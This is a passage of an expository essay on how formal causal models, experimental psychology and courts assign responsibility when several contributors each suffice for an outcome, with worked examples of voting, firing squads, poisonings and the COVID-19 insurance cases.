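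It is also unclear how making "cause" more precise could pick out one rock. Only one of Al and Betty's possible teams could have won, so it makes sense to say that their playing apart kept only one team from winning the championship. But two rocks can break a window together. Swanson suggests that perhaps only one of the two processes can be complete, in which case it would be indeterminate which one was. In symmetric overdetermination, though, both processes run to completion by definition.

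Perhaps "cause" is instead indeterminate between a meaning on which each throw is a cause and one on which neither is. That is more plausible, but it would make individualism and collectivism just two acceptable ways to use the word.

Swanson's main objection to individualism is that it makes overdetermination look like joint causation. An individualist lists both throws as causes whether one rock was enough to break the window or both were needed. Collectivists can avoid this without indeterminacy, because they count each throw as a cause only when both were needed. Individualists can also distinguish the cases, but by how they explain the outcome rather than by which causes they list. Halpern and Pearl, whose earlier definitions face the same objection, note that dropping one match is a reasonable explanation of a forest fire only if one match was enough.

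Swanson also blames individualism for Livengood's finding that votes for losing candidates can count as causes of the winner's victory. But collectivism doesn't solve that problem, because conjunctive causes under the modified definition can also include votes for a loser, as in the 5–2–2 election.

He is more convincing when he warns against calling overdetermining events "partial" causes, which suggests that each supplied only some of what the effect needed. Halpern's phrase "part of a cause" can mislead in the same way. Under the modified definition, if Jane and Julie each give Bob half a lethal dose of poison, each half dose is a cause of his death, but if each gives him a full lethal dose, each dose is only part of a cause. Being part of a cause therefore means that at least one other event would also have had to be different to prevent the outcome, not that the event contributed less.

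Under the modified definition, the two full doses count as a cause of Bob's death only together, so the definition is collectivist. If we call each part of a cause a "cause", it becomes individualist about poisoners, riflemen and voters. We can speak this way and still use the conjunctive causes to work out that saving Bob would have required stopping both women.

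## How responsible is each contributor?

Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, each person who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory whether the vote was 6–5 or 11–0, although the winner needed every one of those votes only in the 6–5 case. Chockler and Halpern measure this difference with a degree of responsibility, a number between 0 and 1.

An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For an event that is a cause, let k be the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on it. The event's degree of responsibility is then 1/(k + 1). In condition AC2, k is the smallest number of variables in W that we have to change from their actual values.

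- At 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.
- At 11–0, five other voters have to switch to make the vote 6–5. The degree is 1/6.
- At 1001–0, 500 others have to switch to make the vote 501–500. The degree is 1/501.

In a threshold model with m contributors, where any t of them are enough to produce the outcome, m − t of the others have to drop out before a given contributor becomes decisive. Each contributor's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(m − t + 1). If two riflemen each fire a shot that would have been fatal alone, m is 2 and t is 1, so each has a degree of 1/2.

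Other formulas would rank these elections in the same order. For example, if the degree of responsibility halved with every change, each voter at 11–0 would have 1/32 instead of 1/6. Halpern titles a section of his book *Actual Causality* "A Naive Definition of Responsibility", and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for this measure.

That name suits one of their own uses for the measure, checking software. If a program has to satisfy some condition at least once and three of its states do so, each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the program still meets the condition if any two of them fail. An engineer who wants a reliable system will therefore want every component to have a low degree.

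### Responsibility for part of a cause

Chockler and Halpern could rely on a proof that causes under the original definition are always single events. Under the modified definition, a rifleman's shot is only part of a cause, so we need a different formula. Halpern's book gives one, and *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies it to groups whose plans fail. For each cause that includes the event, we add the number of events in the cause to the number of variables we have to hold fixed. If the smallest total is k, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/k.

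For votes and shootings, we don't have to freeze anything, and the smallest cause has m − t + 1 members, so the results are the same as before. The formula also covers people who fail to act. Suppose a road upgrade requires one worker to lay cables and another to surface the road, and neither does. Either omission alone would have ruined the plan, so each worker has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the plan had n such tasks and none were done, each omission would have a degree of 1/n.

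In plans like this, where doing a task never gets in the way of the goal, Alechina and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly check whether something is a cause of the failure. Finding the degree of responsibility is NP-complete, because it requires finding the smallest cause that includes the event.

Counting frozen variables matters in cases of preemption. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, Chockler and Halpern give her throw a degree of 1. Her throw becomes decisive once we hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0, its actual value, so we have changed nothing. Under the newer formula, her degree is only 1/2, because we count one event and one frozen variable. This makes her no more responsible than one of two riflemen, even though only her rock hit the bottle.

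The newer formula does have an advantage when we add detail to a model. When we added variables for how the forest fire started, the lightning went from being part of a cause to being a cause by itself. Its degree under the newer formula is still 1/2, because we now count the lightning and one frozen variable instead of the lightning and the match. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, adding the same variables raises the lightning's degree from 1/2 to 1.

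### Do the degrees have to add up to one?

Contributors don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them, because the total of their degrees varies. In a 6–5 election, the six winning voters have a degree of 1 each, for a total of 6. At 11–0, the eleven voters have 1/6 each, for a total of 11/6. In general, when there are m contributors and t are enough to produce the outcome, the total is m/(m − t + 1). It is always 1 when a single contributor is enough, as with the two riflemen.

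Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, which would be a fault in a rule for dividing a bill. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment. If one rock was enough to break it, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and they ask whether Suzy and Billy should each pay $50. If it took both rocks, each throw has a degree of 1, and Suzy and Billy would pay $200 in total under the same rule.

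Responsibility needn't be divided among contributors. When Jane and Julie each give Bob half a deadly dose of poison, either could have saved him by doing nothing. Jane's power to save him doesn't reduce Julie's, so they can both be fully responsible. But individual amounts of responsibility shouldn't be added up to measure the group's. If each winning voter's responsibility is 1 in a 6–5 vote and 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, the total falls from 6 to 11/6, although the winning voters could together have reversed either result.

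The measure also ignores how many other people were decisive. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern accept that a voter in the larger election may feel less responsible, since she wasn't the only one who voted for the winner. They suggest that the Shapley value, a tool from game theory, might distinguish the two cases.

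### Should extra contributors reduce responsibility?

A rifleman who shoots alone has a degree of responsibility of 1. If a second man also fires, the first rifleman's degree falls to 1/2, and if ten men fire live rounds, it is 1/10, even though he does the same thing each time and his bullet is always enough to kill. A murderer could therefore lower his own degree of responsibility by persuading other people to shoot too.

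If ten people each give Bob a tenth of a deadly dose of poison, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If each instead gives him a full deadly dose, each one's degree falls to 1/10, even though each has given him ten times as much poison.

This makes sense if the number measures how close each person came to being decisive. With ten full doses, one person's restraint could have saved Bob only if the other nine had also held back. That is useful for preventing another poisoning, but we learn little from it about how badly each poisoner behaved. A lower degree of responsibility is easier to accept for voters in a landslide, because no single ballot was enough to elect anyone.

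Contributions of different sizes raise a further problem. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a porch can hold 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern say each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and they propose adding weights so that the person who dumped more is more responsible. But the porch would have held either load alone, so each person is a but-for cause with a degree of 1.

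Both people still get a degree of responsibility of 1 when we include their weights. The proposed formula divides a contributor's weight by the sum of that weight and the weight of the others we have to change, and here we don't have to change any others. If the porch can hold only 99 pounds, either load is enough to break it, and the proposal works as intended, giving degrees of 900/1,000 and 100/1,000.

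### What did the contributors know?

So far we have assumed that we know exactly what happened. To take account of what a person knew when she acted, Chockler and Halpern define her degree of blame as her expected degree of responsibility. We calculate it by multiplying her degree of responsibility in each situation she considered possible by the probability she gave that situation, then adding the results.

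In Williamson's firing squad, ten marksmen shoot, but only one has live bullets. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1, and the other nine have 0. Each marksman's degree of blame is the probability he assigned to his having the live bullets. If he thought all ten were equally likely to have them, his degree of blame is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

If all ten rifles are live and everyone knows it, each man's degree of responsibility is 1/10, and because there is no uncertainty, so is his degree of blame. The blame is the same as in the squad with one live rifle, although the men face quite different choices. With one live rifle, each man takes a 10% chance of being the only killer, whereas with ten, each knows that he will put a fatal bullet into the prisoner and that the prisoner would die even without it. The degree of blame is an average of the possible degrees of responsibility,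 so a 10% chance of full responsibility counts the same as the certainty of a 1/10 degree.

False beliefs can make a person's degree of blame differ from his degree of responsibility. In a firing squad where all ten rifles hold live rounds, each man's degree of responsibility is 1/10, whatever he believes. But his degree of blame is 1 if he is sure that only his rifle holds a live round, and 0 if he is sure that his holds the only blank.

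The same can happen in an election. Suppose one of eleven voters supports the eventual winner and thinks each of the other ten is equally likely to vote either way. Averaging her degree of responsibility over all the possible results, including those in which her candidate loses, gives her a degree of blame of about 0.40 for the victory. If the result is 11–0, her degree of responsibility is 1/6, and so is her expected degree of responsibility once she knows the result.

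We can also assess blame using the beliefs a person ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1, but his degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed. His degree of blame is much higher relative to what he would have believed if he had read the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

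Their definition leaves out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) also consider how much the agent values each outcome, as well as how likely she thinks it is.

### Dividing a fixed total

If we do want shares that add up to one, we can count sufficient sets. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) does this, starting from the NESS test. In its example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, and any two of them could have done it. A walker is either necessary or not in a particular sufficient set, but the number of sets in which she was necessary gives her overall contribution.

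Each walker is necessary in the two pairs she belongs to, and nobody is necessary in the set of all three. Dividing each walker's count of two by the total of six gives her a share of 1/3. This is a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

In the 11–0 election, each voter is necessary in 252 sufficient sets, so by symmetry each has a 1/11 share of responsibility. At 6–5, the only sufficient set of winning votes contains all six, so each of those voters has a 1/6 share.

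*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility. To calculate it, we let the contributors change what they did one at a time, in a random order, until the outcome no longer occurs. Each contributor's share of responsibility is the probability that their change is the one that prevents the outcome.

In an 11–0 vote, the sixth voter to switch gets the credit, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be sixth, so each has a share of 1/11. In a 6–5 vote, the first winning voter to switch gets the credit, so each of the six has a share of 1/6. For a 7–4 vote, Baier and colleagues print a share of 1/4 for each winning voter, but seven equal shares must each be 1/7.

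When all m contributors have the same role, both methods give each a share of 1/m, whatever the threshold. Two people therefore each get 1/2, whether each supplies half a deadly dose or a full one. Because the shares always add up to 1, they don't show whether the outcome was overdetermined.

In *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, Felsenthal and Machover (2008) object to dividing a fixed total of responsibility among voters. If three people all vote yes, each gets a share of 1/3 whether the rule requires two votes or all three, although under unanimity any one of them could have blocked the proposal. Felsenthal and Machover instead consider every set of yes voters large enough to pass the proposal, and measure a voter's responsibility as the fraction of those sets in which that voter is necessary. Under majority rule, each voter is necessary in two of the four sets and gets 1/2.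 Under unanimity, the only such set needs all three voters, so each gets 1.

| Case | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees; Baier and colleagues | Felsenthal and Machover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two half doses of poison | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two live rifles | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ten live rifles | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/1,023 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 8–3 vote | 1/3 | 1/8 | 21/37 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 | 252/1,024 |

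Felsenthal and Machover's measure works less well for shootings. Any non-empty group of the ten riflemen is sufficient for the death, which makes 1,023 groups, and each man is necessary only in the group containing him alone. The ten men's degrees of responsibility therefore add up to less than 1%, even though each fired a fatal bullet. The measure also ranks contributors differently from Chockler and Halpern's, which assigns more responsibility to each of two riflemen than to a voter on the winning side of an 8–3 vote. Felsenthal and Machover's assigns more to the voter.

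They prefer to count only sets made up of people who voted yes, because they think a decisive voter should never have a lower degree than one who wasn't decisive. If we also count sets that include people who voted no, each winning voter at 6–5 gets 252/1,024, the same as at 11–0.

One argument against fixed totals is that a contributor's share can fall when it contributes more. Suppose it takes 11 units of a toxin to kill the fish in a river. One company dumps 6 units, another dumps 5, and five more dump 1 each. The largest polluter's share under the normalised index is 11/23, or about 47.8%. If it buys one of the smallest companies and dumps 7 units, its share falls to 17/36, or about 47.2%. If a regulator divided a fixed fine according to these shares, the largest polluter would pay less after increasing its pollution. On Felsenthal and Machover's measure, its degree is 1 before and after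 the takeover, because the fish would have lived without its pollution.

### When one person influences another

Some of the surplus contributors may act only because someone else did. In *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) consider a majority vote among A, B and C in which B always copies A. All three vote no. If A had voted yes, B would have followed, and the proposal would have passed. A therefore has a power of 1 on this occasion, while B and C have 0, because neither could have changed the outcome by changing only their own vote.

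If we don't know whether B was copying A, we use probabilities to estimate A's power. In one of Beisbart and Bovens's calculations, B copies A with probability 0.2 and votes no regardless of A with probability 0.4. The remaining possibilities don't fit the votes they actually cast, so the estimate of A's power is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

This method credits an opinion leader for the votes she brings with her. But it applies the but-for test to one voter at a time, so when three people vote no independently, it assigns none of them any power. If A, B and C all vote no and B is copying A, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives A a degree of responsibility of 1. It gives B and C 1/2 each, since either would become decisive if the other switched.

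Baier and colleagues also take into account how contributors influence each other. Suppose three accident victims each need a helper and four bystanders pass in turn. The first helps and the others don't, so at least one victim dies. If the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third could have saved everyone by helping. If the third didn't help, the second and fourth would both have had to. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the responsibility to the third bystander, 1/6 each to the second and fourth, and none to the first.

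Baier and colleagues' method considers only what people could have done differently. When Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and hers gets there first, the method doesn't let us suppose that Billy throws and his rock misses, because the rock isn't an agent. Suzy and Billy are therefore equally responsible for the broken bottle. Baier and colleagues defend this by comparing them to two assassins who shoot at the same time, both of whom they think would be morally and legally responsible whichever bullet arrived first. That may be right about the assassins' guilt, but the method no longer distinguishes the person who broke the bottle from the person who would have.

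### Is there one quantity to measure?

The measures diverge even more when contributors have different roles. Suppose a large company dumps 70 kilograms of pollutant into a river, two small companies dump 30 each, and 100 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. The large company is a but-for cause of the deaths, but neither small company is, because the fish would have died even without its 30 kilograms.

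| Measure | Large company | Each small company |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Baier and colleagues | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Felsenthal and Machover | 1 | 1/3 |

The large company is twice, three times or four times as responsible as a small one, depending on the measure. Braham and van Hees's figures also depend on counting sufficient sets that include unnecessary members. If they counted only minimal sets, the shares would be 1/2 for the large company and 1/4 for each small one.

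Some theories of degrees of causation measure how necessary a cause was, and others measure how close it came to being sufficient. The two can rank causes in opposite orders. Suppose ten people poison Bob. A full deadly dose from each would be sufficient by itself, while a tenth of a dose from each would be far from sufficient. Yet Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each poisoner a higher degree in the second case, because all ten are needed to kill him. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, take this kind of disagreement as a reason to doubt that causation comes in degrees at all.

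Baron and colleagues agree that some people are more culpable than others, but think we can explain this without degrees of causation. In an example they take from Carolina Sartorio, two people each release ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the lake, while all but a drop of the second person's evaporates. We can say that the first person caused more pollution without saying that he was more of a cause of the pollution.

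Dividing an outcome among its contributors works for pollution because pollution comes in amounts. A death doesn't, so we can't say that each of ten riflemen caused a tenth of it. We can still report that ten men fired and that one bullet was enough. A degree of responsibility of 1/10 conveys less, since each voter in a 19–0 election has the same degree even though one vote wasn't enough to win.

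## How do people judge these cases?

People hold individuals responsible for outcomes that would have happened without them. In experiments on teams and committees, participants usually rate a contributor as less responsible when more of the others would have had to act differently to make that contributor decisive. This pattern fits Chockler and Halpern's formula, which sets responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of others who would have had to act differently.

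Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first test of the formula in *Spreading the blame*. Each of 69 people joined a team with three computer players and had twelve seconds per round to count the triangles in a complicated figure. Under one rule, the team won if at least one player got the exact number. Under another, it lost if any player was off by more than two, and under a third, it lost if the players' errors added up to more than six. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

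Suppose that under the second rule, John is off by four and Toby by three. Correcting one answer would not have saved the team, so neither is responsible under the but-for test, while the formula gives each 1/2, or 5 on the scale. People might instead match responsibility to the size of the error, giving John 4 and Toby 3. The formula's median correlation with participants' ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. The formula was the best fit for 52 of the 69 people, matching for the other 17, and the but-for test for none.

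The size of an error still affected how much blame people gave. Under the second rule, they gave more blame for an error of four than for an error of three, even though an error of three was already enough to lose the round.

### Do people just divide the blame?

When everyone on a team has the same role, ratings could also fall because people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. To test this, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, gave players different roles. Their team wins only if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. B can therefore replace A, but C and D can't. In one experiment, 61 students rated from 0 to 10 how much they blamed each player for a loss:

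| Who succeeds | Changes to others that make A decisive (k) | 1/(k + 1) | Average blame for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B | 3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 6.95 |

A got much less blame when B succeeded than when C did, even though three players failed either way, so people were not only dividing blame among those who failed. An experiment with 83 other students had the same result, as did one with 40 people and a different team structure. In the latter, the rating scale stopped at 20, but the average ratings for four players who all failed added up to about 61, so participants were not dividing a fixed total either.

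But the formula exaggerates the differences. Under the formula, A's blame should triple between the first row and the last, but it rose by only about a fifth. The small rise when C succeeded could be due to chance.

The formula also gives all four players 1/3 when everyone fails, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues think people consider how many ways there are to make a player decisive. There is one way for A, which is for C and D to succeed, and there are two for C, because D must succeed along with either A or B. Zultan and colleagues replace k with a number whose reciprocal is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes the different ways require. C's two ways require two changes each, so k becomes 1 and C's degree of responsibility rises to 1/2, while A's stays at 1/3.

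### When the formula gets the order wrong

Suppose all four players on a team fail. If one success would have been enough to win, each player could have saved the team, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed four successes, a player's success would have mattered only if the other three had also succeeded, so each has a degree of 1/4. In an experiment with 40 people, reported in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013), participants instead held a player more responsible when the team had needed everyone to succeed.

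In that team, each failure was enough to lose the game, just as a full dose of poison is enough to kill. In the other team, it took all four failures to lose, just as it would take four quarter doses to kill. The participants' ratings are therefore consistent with the objection that the formula shouldn't assign less responsibility to people who each give a full dose.

But when everybody succeeded, participants gave more credit to players whose success the team had needed than to players who could each have won the game alone. Lagnado and colleagues explain both results by a player's criticality, meaning how much the team depends on her before anyone acts. A player whose success the team needs is highly critical, whether she then succeeds or fails.

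People also rate a player higher the closer he was to being decisive. In a set of games where the player's criticality stayed the same, his average rating was 48 when two others would have had to change for him to be decisive, about 58 when only one would, and higher still when he was already decisive.

Criticality may also help explain why people feel less responsible for not helping a victim when other bystanders are present. If one helper would have been enough and nobody helped, every bystander was decisive, so the formula gives each a degree of 1 however many there were.

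### Committee votes

*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on voting. In the last one, a policy needed two votes to pass, and between two and five members of a five-person committee voted for it. Fifty people rated how important one supporter's vote was for the policy passing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

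Langenhoff and colleagues fitted these ratings with a line of about 22.5 + 65.7/(k + 1), where k is the number of unnecessary votes. This gives each vote an importance of 88 with two supporters, 55 with three, 44 with four and 39 with five. The first unnecessary vote therefore makes the most difference, and each vote remains fairly important even in a unanimous committee. Dividing credit equally among the supporters would produce a similarly shaped curve, though, because the number of votes needed was always two.

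Their first experiment separates these explanations better. Forty people judged 27 committees in which the number of votes needed varied. Their importance ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with closeness to being decisive, measured by 1/(k + 1), and 0.54 with the number of people who voted for the actual result. Using both gave the best fit, at 0.92. Participants rated the only vote for a policy that needed one about 22 points more important than each of five votes for a policy that needed all five, even though the formula gives all these votes a degree of 1.

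In the second experiment, 208 people rated how responsible committee members were for the results of 170 different votes. Both factors mattered again, but people also assigned more responsibility to members whose votes were surprising. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum analyze what appears to be the same experiment in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*. When a policy failed, participants held a member who had voted against it more responsible if her party supported it. When a policy passed, the party of a member who had voted for it made no significant difference.

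### Responsible, wrong, or a cause?

Lagnado and colleagues describe a real case in which three police marksmen shot a drunk barrister who was pointing a gun at the police. The bullets hit his brain, heart and liver, and the coroner judged that any of the three wounds would have killed him. All three were official causes of death, but an inquest found every shot lawful. So people can count each shot as a cause without blaming anyone who fired.

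Judgments of wrongdoing also differ from judgments of responsibility. In Langenhoff and colleagues' third experiment, with 236 people, one group judged votes to change the font of government documents and another judged votes to bring back corporal punishment in schools. A third group rated how wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. Their ratings averaged 89 out of 100 and hardly changed with the number of other supporters or with how close a vote was to being decisive.

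For the font, people rated responsibility an estimated 19 points or so higher for a decisive vote than for one that was one change away from being decisive, apart from any effect of the number of supporters. For corporal punishment, the estimated difference was less than 5 points and may have been zero. The fourth experiment did not confirm this difference between neutral and bad policies, but wrongness again depended mainly on how bad people thought the policy was. So a committee member who finds others to vote with her may seem less responsible for a bad policy, but her vote doesn't seem any less wrong.

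People are much less willing to say that someone *caused* an outcome. Livengood and colleagues told participants about a computer system that crashes if two people log in at once. Lauren and Jane both log in, and it crashes. Each log-in is necessary for the crash, so each is a cause under the but-for test and all three Halpern–Pearl definitions.

In one version, the company allowed Lauren to log in but not Jane. The 72 people who read it rated their agreement with two claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average was 5.21 for "Jane caused the system to crash" and 2.42 for the same claim about Lauren. Another 71 people read a version with no rule about who could log in. Their average for both claims was 2.70, so they tended to deny that either woman caused the crash.

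This makes it risky to defend collectivism by appealing to what people say. If people denied that either of two riflemen caused a death, they might only be reluctant to say that one of several contributors "caused" an outcome. People also deny that either Lauren or Jane caused the outcome in their case, even though collectivists agree that each of them was a cause.

### When the expected event gets the credit

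Jane's case fits a common pattern. People tend to pick out the event that is unusual or breaks a rule when an outcome needs two events, but they often pick out the one that is normal or follows the rules when either event is enough.

Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, give the example of a student, Bob, who finds history easy and maths hard, and passes both exams. People tend to say that he graduated because he passed maths if he needed to pass both, but because he passed history if he needed to pass only one. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe reported this reversal in 2017, and other researchers have since replicated it many times, including with collisions between billiard balls.

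Quillien and Barlev suggest that people imagine alternatives to what happened, giving more weight to likelier ones, and choose as the cause the event most closely associated with the outcome. Suppose Bob has a 90% chance of passing history and, independently, a 30% chance of passing maths. If he needs both to graduate, graduating has a correlation of 0.93 with passing maths and 0.20 with passing history. If he needs only one, the correlation is 0.82 for history but only 0.18 for maths, because passing maths matters only if he fails history, which rarely happens.

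The reversal is a problem for one way of adding normality to the Halpern–Pearl definitions, a method for grading causes that Halpern developed with Hitchcock. The method considers the most normal situation in which neither the event nor the outcome occurs, and gives the event a higher grade the more normal that situation is.

If Bob needs to pass both exams to graduate, the method rates maths as a cause by how normal it would be for him to pass history and fail maths. That is more normal than passing maths and failing history, so maths gets the higher rating, as it should. But if passing either exam is enough, he fails to graduate only if he fails both. The method then uses the same situation to rate both exams and rates them equally, so it cannot explain why people prefer history as the cause.

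### Which states won the 2020 election for Biden?

Quillien and Barlev tested their account on the 2020 US presidential election. About four weeks after the vote, they showed 207 politically informed Americans a map of the results. For each state that Joe Biden had won, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that he "won the presidency because he won" that state. Sixty per cent of the participants were Democrats and 10% were Republicans.

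Biden received 306 electoral votes and needed 270. California, with 55, was the only state whose loss would have cost him the presidency by itself. He could have lost either New York, with 29, or Georgia, with 16, and still won, but not both. Each would have been decisive if he had lost the other, so the 1/(k + 1) formula gives each a degree of 1/2.

But Georgia's result was much more in doubt than New York's. To account for such differences, Quillien and Barlev used two sets of election forecasts, with 40,000 and 80,000 simulated results. They changed the result in one state at a time and checked whether the winner changed. They then multiplied the average effect by a measure of how much the state's result varied between simulations. By this calculation, a state that Biden was almost certain to win, such as California, has little causal strength, even though he could not have won without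 it.

The measure accurately predicted how participants rated the states. In Bob's exams, either one success was enough or every success was necessary. The election fell between those extremes, so the same explanation seems to work there too.

### Do the ratings favour one definition?

The success of the 1/(k + 1) formula doesn't show that the original Halpern–Pearl definition is better than the modified one, because Halpern's formula for parts of causes gives the same numbers for votes like these. In all these experiments, participants rated individual people, exams or states. An individualist can interpret a rating of 55 for one supporter's vote as the rating of a cause, while a collectivist can interpret it as the rating of part of a cause. To test collectivism directly, researchers would also need to ask whether the votes caused the result only as a group.

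One of Zultan and colleagues' results does bear on a difference between the definitions. When B succeeds and the other three players fail, A's failure does no harm, because B has done what the team needed from either of them. The team loses because of C and D. A's failure is like loading a gun that nobody fires. Under the modified and updated definitions and the NESS test, it is not even part of a cause of the loss. Under the original definition it is a cause, because we may suppose that B failed while C and D succeeded.

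Participants still gave A an average of 3.69 out of 10 for blame, and players in A's position got 4.46 on a seven-point scale and 8.13 out of 20 in the other two experiments. These ratings don't clearly support the original definition, because the question was about blame and A did fail at the task. In the triangle game, people also gave more blame for larger errors that made no difference to the result, so they may have blamed A for playing badly without thinking that A helped cause the loss.

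## How do courts treat several sufficient contributors?

Courts in the United States and the United Kingdom usually start with the but-for test. But if two people each do enough to cause the same harm, each could escape liability under that test by arguing that the other's act would have caused the harm anyway, and the victim would get nothing. Courts therefore make an exception and treat both as causes. They agree much less on how much each person has to pay.

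### Two fires that merge

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. As Kohn (2022) explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, the other fire alone would have done all the damage, yet the court treated the railway company as a cause. Law students still learn the case, although few modern courts have had to apply it.

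Restatements are influential summaries of American common law. Section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* adopts the but-for test, and section 27 adds the exception. If each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each is "regarded as a factual cause of the harm". This verdict is individualist, like the NESS test's, though a collectivist could accept it as a rule of law because of the word "regarded".

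The exception is narrow, because most harms with several causes resemble the two half doses of poison, which the but-for test handles correctly. The Restatements of 1939 and 1965 also offered a looser test of whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Garmisa (2021) reports that the third Restatement dropped this test, and that the highest court of Massachusetts then chose the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

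*Paroline v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2014) gives the main reason for making exceptions. Someone harmed by one wrongdoer has a remedy, so it would be absurd to deny one to someone harmed by several, who may well be hurt more badly. The argument concerns the purpose of the law, and a collectivist about causation could accept it. It is weaker when the second fire is natural, because the property would then have burned even if everyone had behaved properly.

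### Two hunters and one shot

*Summers v. Tice* (1948) looks similar, but only one of the two defendants caused the injury, and nobody could tell which. Both men were hunters who carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one of them could prove that he had not caused the injury.

One hunter's shot was a but-for cause of the injury and the other's missed, as in the firing squad with a single live rifle, so the injury was not overdetermined. We are uncertain only about whose shot hit. Halpern suggests representing such uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the possible contexts. If each hunter has a probability of 1/2 of being the cause, the plaintiff can't show that either man more likely than not injured him, as civil cases usually require.

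Section 28 of the third Restatement treats this as a question of burden of proof. The plaintiff must sue everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed him to the risk and show that at least one of them harmed him. If he can't reasonably be expected to prove which one did, the defendants must prove that they did not. A hunter can then escape liability by showing that the pellet came from the other gun. The railway company in *Anderson* had no such defense, because the court could hold it liable even with full knowledge of both fires.

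In *FCA v. Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court adapted the facts of *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), a Canadian case about hunters, into a hypothetical where two bullets hit a hiker at once and either would have killed him instantly. The court thought it contrary to common sense to say that neither shot caused the death.

It can be hard to tell which kind of case we have. Kohn imagines that Ellen has lunch with two colleagues who both have COVID-19, then catches it and dies. One colleague knew she was infected and the other had no reason to suspect it. Kohn argues that Ellen's estate could rely on *Anderson* to sue the colleague who knew, since exposure to either was probably enough to infect Ellen.

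But even if each exposure could have infected Ellen, only one may have done so. If the virus came from only one colleague, the case is more like *Summers*, and the section 28 rule wouldn't help the estate, because it applies only when all the possible causes were wrongful. The estate's claim could therefore depend on whether both colleagues' viruses contributed to the infection, which might be impossible to find out.

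### When nobody's contribution was enough

Section 27 as worded covers riflemen but not voters in a landslide, though an official comment extends it to them. The U.S. Supreme Court describes the comment's example in *Paroline*. Three people independently lean on a car at the same time, and it rolls off a cliff. Any two of them could have moved the car, but none could have moved it alone. Under the comment, each of the three is a factual cause of the car's destruction.

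*FCA v. Arch* raised this problem on a national scale. Many businesses had insurance against interruption caused by an infectious disease within 25 miles of their premises. The British government imposed restrictions in March 2020 in response to COVID-19 cases throughout the country. It would probably have imposed the same restrictions everywhere even if one of these areas had been free of the disease. The insurers argued that the local cases therefore had not caused the businesses' losses.

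The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument with an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff, when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but the court found it absurd to conclude that nobody's actions caused the bus to be destroyed. It took the same view of company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough.

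If it takes fourteen people to move the bus, any seven of the twenty form a conjunctive cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because at least seven would have had to stand back to save it. The court instead treated each person as a cause. It likewise held that each case of COVID-19 before the restrictions was a "separate and equally effective cause" of them. A business therefore only had to show that at least one of the cases the government was responding to was within its area.

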